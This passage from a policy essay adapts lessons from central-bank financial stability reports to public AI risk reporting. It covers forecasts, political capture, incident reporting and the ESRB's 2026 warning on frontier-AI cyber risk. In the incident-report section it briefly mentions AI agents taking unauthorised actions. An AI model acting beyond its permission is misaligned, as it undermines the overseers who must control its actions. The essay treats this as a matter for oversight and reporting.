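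A numerical forecast also lets outsiders score the report's accuracy. Attacks did rise markedly from September, so the forecast of 3 in 4 would have had a Brier score of 0.06. That score is not evidence that the method works, because the forecast was invented with hindsight.

### What could go wrong

The second version is several times as long as the first, which is a danger because officials already can't absorb what the IMF writes. It would help to list at most five hazards at the front, put the rest in a table, and require authors to explain any hazard they remove. But a short list can still leave out an important hazard. The Bank of England listed only six vulnerabilities in 2006, and funding wasn't one of them.

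A second worry is box-ticking. If the law requires a heading such as "emerging threats", a timid author can fill the section with bland sentences that make no real judgement, and a regulator can do the same with its explanations. A checklist for good presentation, such as Čihák's, wouldn't catch this. Scoring past judgements would catch some of it, because an evaluator can count the sentences that contain nothing to score.

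When Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, started publishing financial stability reports, Johansson and colleagues recall, many people argued that an official assessment could itself unsettle the markets. The bank went ahead, and central banks around the world followed. In 2008 it had two troubled banks, Carnegie and the Swedish arm of Iceland's Kaupthing, announce that they had received emergency loans, and the news calmed investors. Northern Rock's customers reacted to similar news by queuing to withdraw their money. One difference is that the Swedish banks already had help when they made their announcements, while the news about Northern Rock broke before the government had guaranteed deposits. This suggests that an AI risk report should present a frightening finding together with the response to it whenever possible.

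A public warning about a bank can start a run, because depositors gain by withdrawing first. Most AI hazards don't create this incentive, since nobody gains by being first to stop using a hospital's computer system. The nearest equivalent is a warning detailed enough to help attackers, and that belongs in the annex.

Political capture is the hardest objection to answer. In the United States, the voting members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council must approve its report before release, so the officials who would have to act on a warning can also water it down. In Britain, the Treasury has a seat on the Financial Policy Committee but no vote, and five of the twelve voting members come from outside the Bank of England and the regulators. The International AI Safety Report is better protected than either because its writers have the final say over the text, but no government has to respond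 to it. The best design would let the writers publish without anyone's approval and require the government to respond. Even then, no drafting rule could stop a hostile government from cutting the writers' budget or no longer inviting them.

### Incident reports and direct alerts

If a report comes out once a year, a hazard that appears at a random time will be reported six months later on average, plus the time it takes to draft the report. Incident reports and alerts provide warning in the meantime.

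In an incident report, a company describes a particular event to the authorities within days, so that other companies can look for the same fault. A yearly summary would come too late for that. New York's 72-hour deadline would be short enough for a case like the breach of the Australian health portal, but the state's definition of an incident would probably exclude one that hurt nobody. The rule should cover agents that act without permission even if they do no damage. In early 2026, the AI reports most needed information about these near misses.

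Companies should also report how much their agents were used. Suppose they report 10 unauthorised actions one year and 30 the next, while the number of tasks rises from 1 million to 10 million. The rate has fallen from 10 per million tasks to 3, although the total has tripled. Readers need both figures, because from the totals alone they would wrongly conclude that the models had got worse, and from the rate alone they would miss the rise in the number of victims. Incident reports can't replace testing, because they can't reveal a hazard that hasn't yet caused an incident.

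An alert concerns one hazard and goes out as soon as somebody sees the need. For example, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which brings together the EU's central banks and financial regulators, adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The board had raised its rating of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

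The ESRB explained how the harm would come about. Software makers usually have about 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but AI can do it in minutes or hours. If many serious flaws are found at once, a bank must either leave some open or install fixes without testing them properly, which may break its own systems. The ESRB also noted that the ECB had told the largest banks to produce a plan by 31 October. On the day of publication, the Riksbank and Finansinspektionen called on Swedish firms to make the problem a priority, according to *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system* (2026).

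The Riksbank had raised much the same concern in its May stability report, but that report's opening summary also covered the war in the Middle East, public debt, hedge funds and property companies. The alert had one subject and came about two months before attacks rose, but it did not estimate losses or likelihood. The board chose to issue a warning rather than a recommendation, which authorities must follow or justify ignoring. The board promised to reassess the danger every quarter.

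Periodic reports remain useful alongside these tools because someone has to compare hazards, follow trends, and check whether anyone responded to last year's alerts.

### Evidence and judgement

No study has isolated the effect of any one of these choices. The study that linked better reports to fewer crises couldn't show which features mattered. The table separates the choices supported by some evidence from those supported mainly by argument.

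| Choice | What supports it | Tried for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to comply or explain | Statistics from 24 central banks on a related arrangement, and mixed cases | No |
| Severity apart from likelihood | Cases: Britain in 2006 and 2018 | Partly: some probabilities, few estimates of harm |
| Same measures each time | Cases of changing ratios; no test of the effect | Partly, by AISI |
| Stated data gaps | Cases: Britain in 2006, hedge funds in 2020 | Yes, but seldom with the name of whoever holds the data |
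| Review of the last edition | Cases in which nobody checked | Not as a standing rule |
| Outside evaluation | Swedish and IMF experience, with mixed results | Apparently not |
| Headline built from the list | Judgement, after many misleading headlines | AISI and the UN panel led with bad news, but not by rule |
| Printed dissent | Judgement | Partly, in the International AI Safety Report |
| Updates at a threshold | Judgement, and the speed of AI progress | Updates yes, thresholds no |
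| Confidential annex | Judgement | Private briefings, but no annex tied to a public report |

Linking the report to action has the best support, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Londono and colleagues found that committees with policy tools tightened their rules after a gloomier report only outside crises. Just before a crisis, they loosened them, possibly to reduce the damage. The committees they studied also had legal powers over banks, while a comply-or-explain duty on its own gives nobody new powers.

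A government could test some of the judgements cheaply by randomly assigning officials to read either the older or the newer style of entry, then asking what they would do next and how much they would spend. A few hundred participants would be enough to detect a large difference. The test would still only measure what officials say in an exercise, and a minister with a real budget might behave differently.
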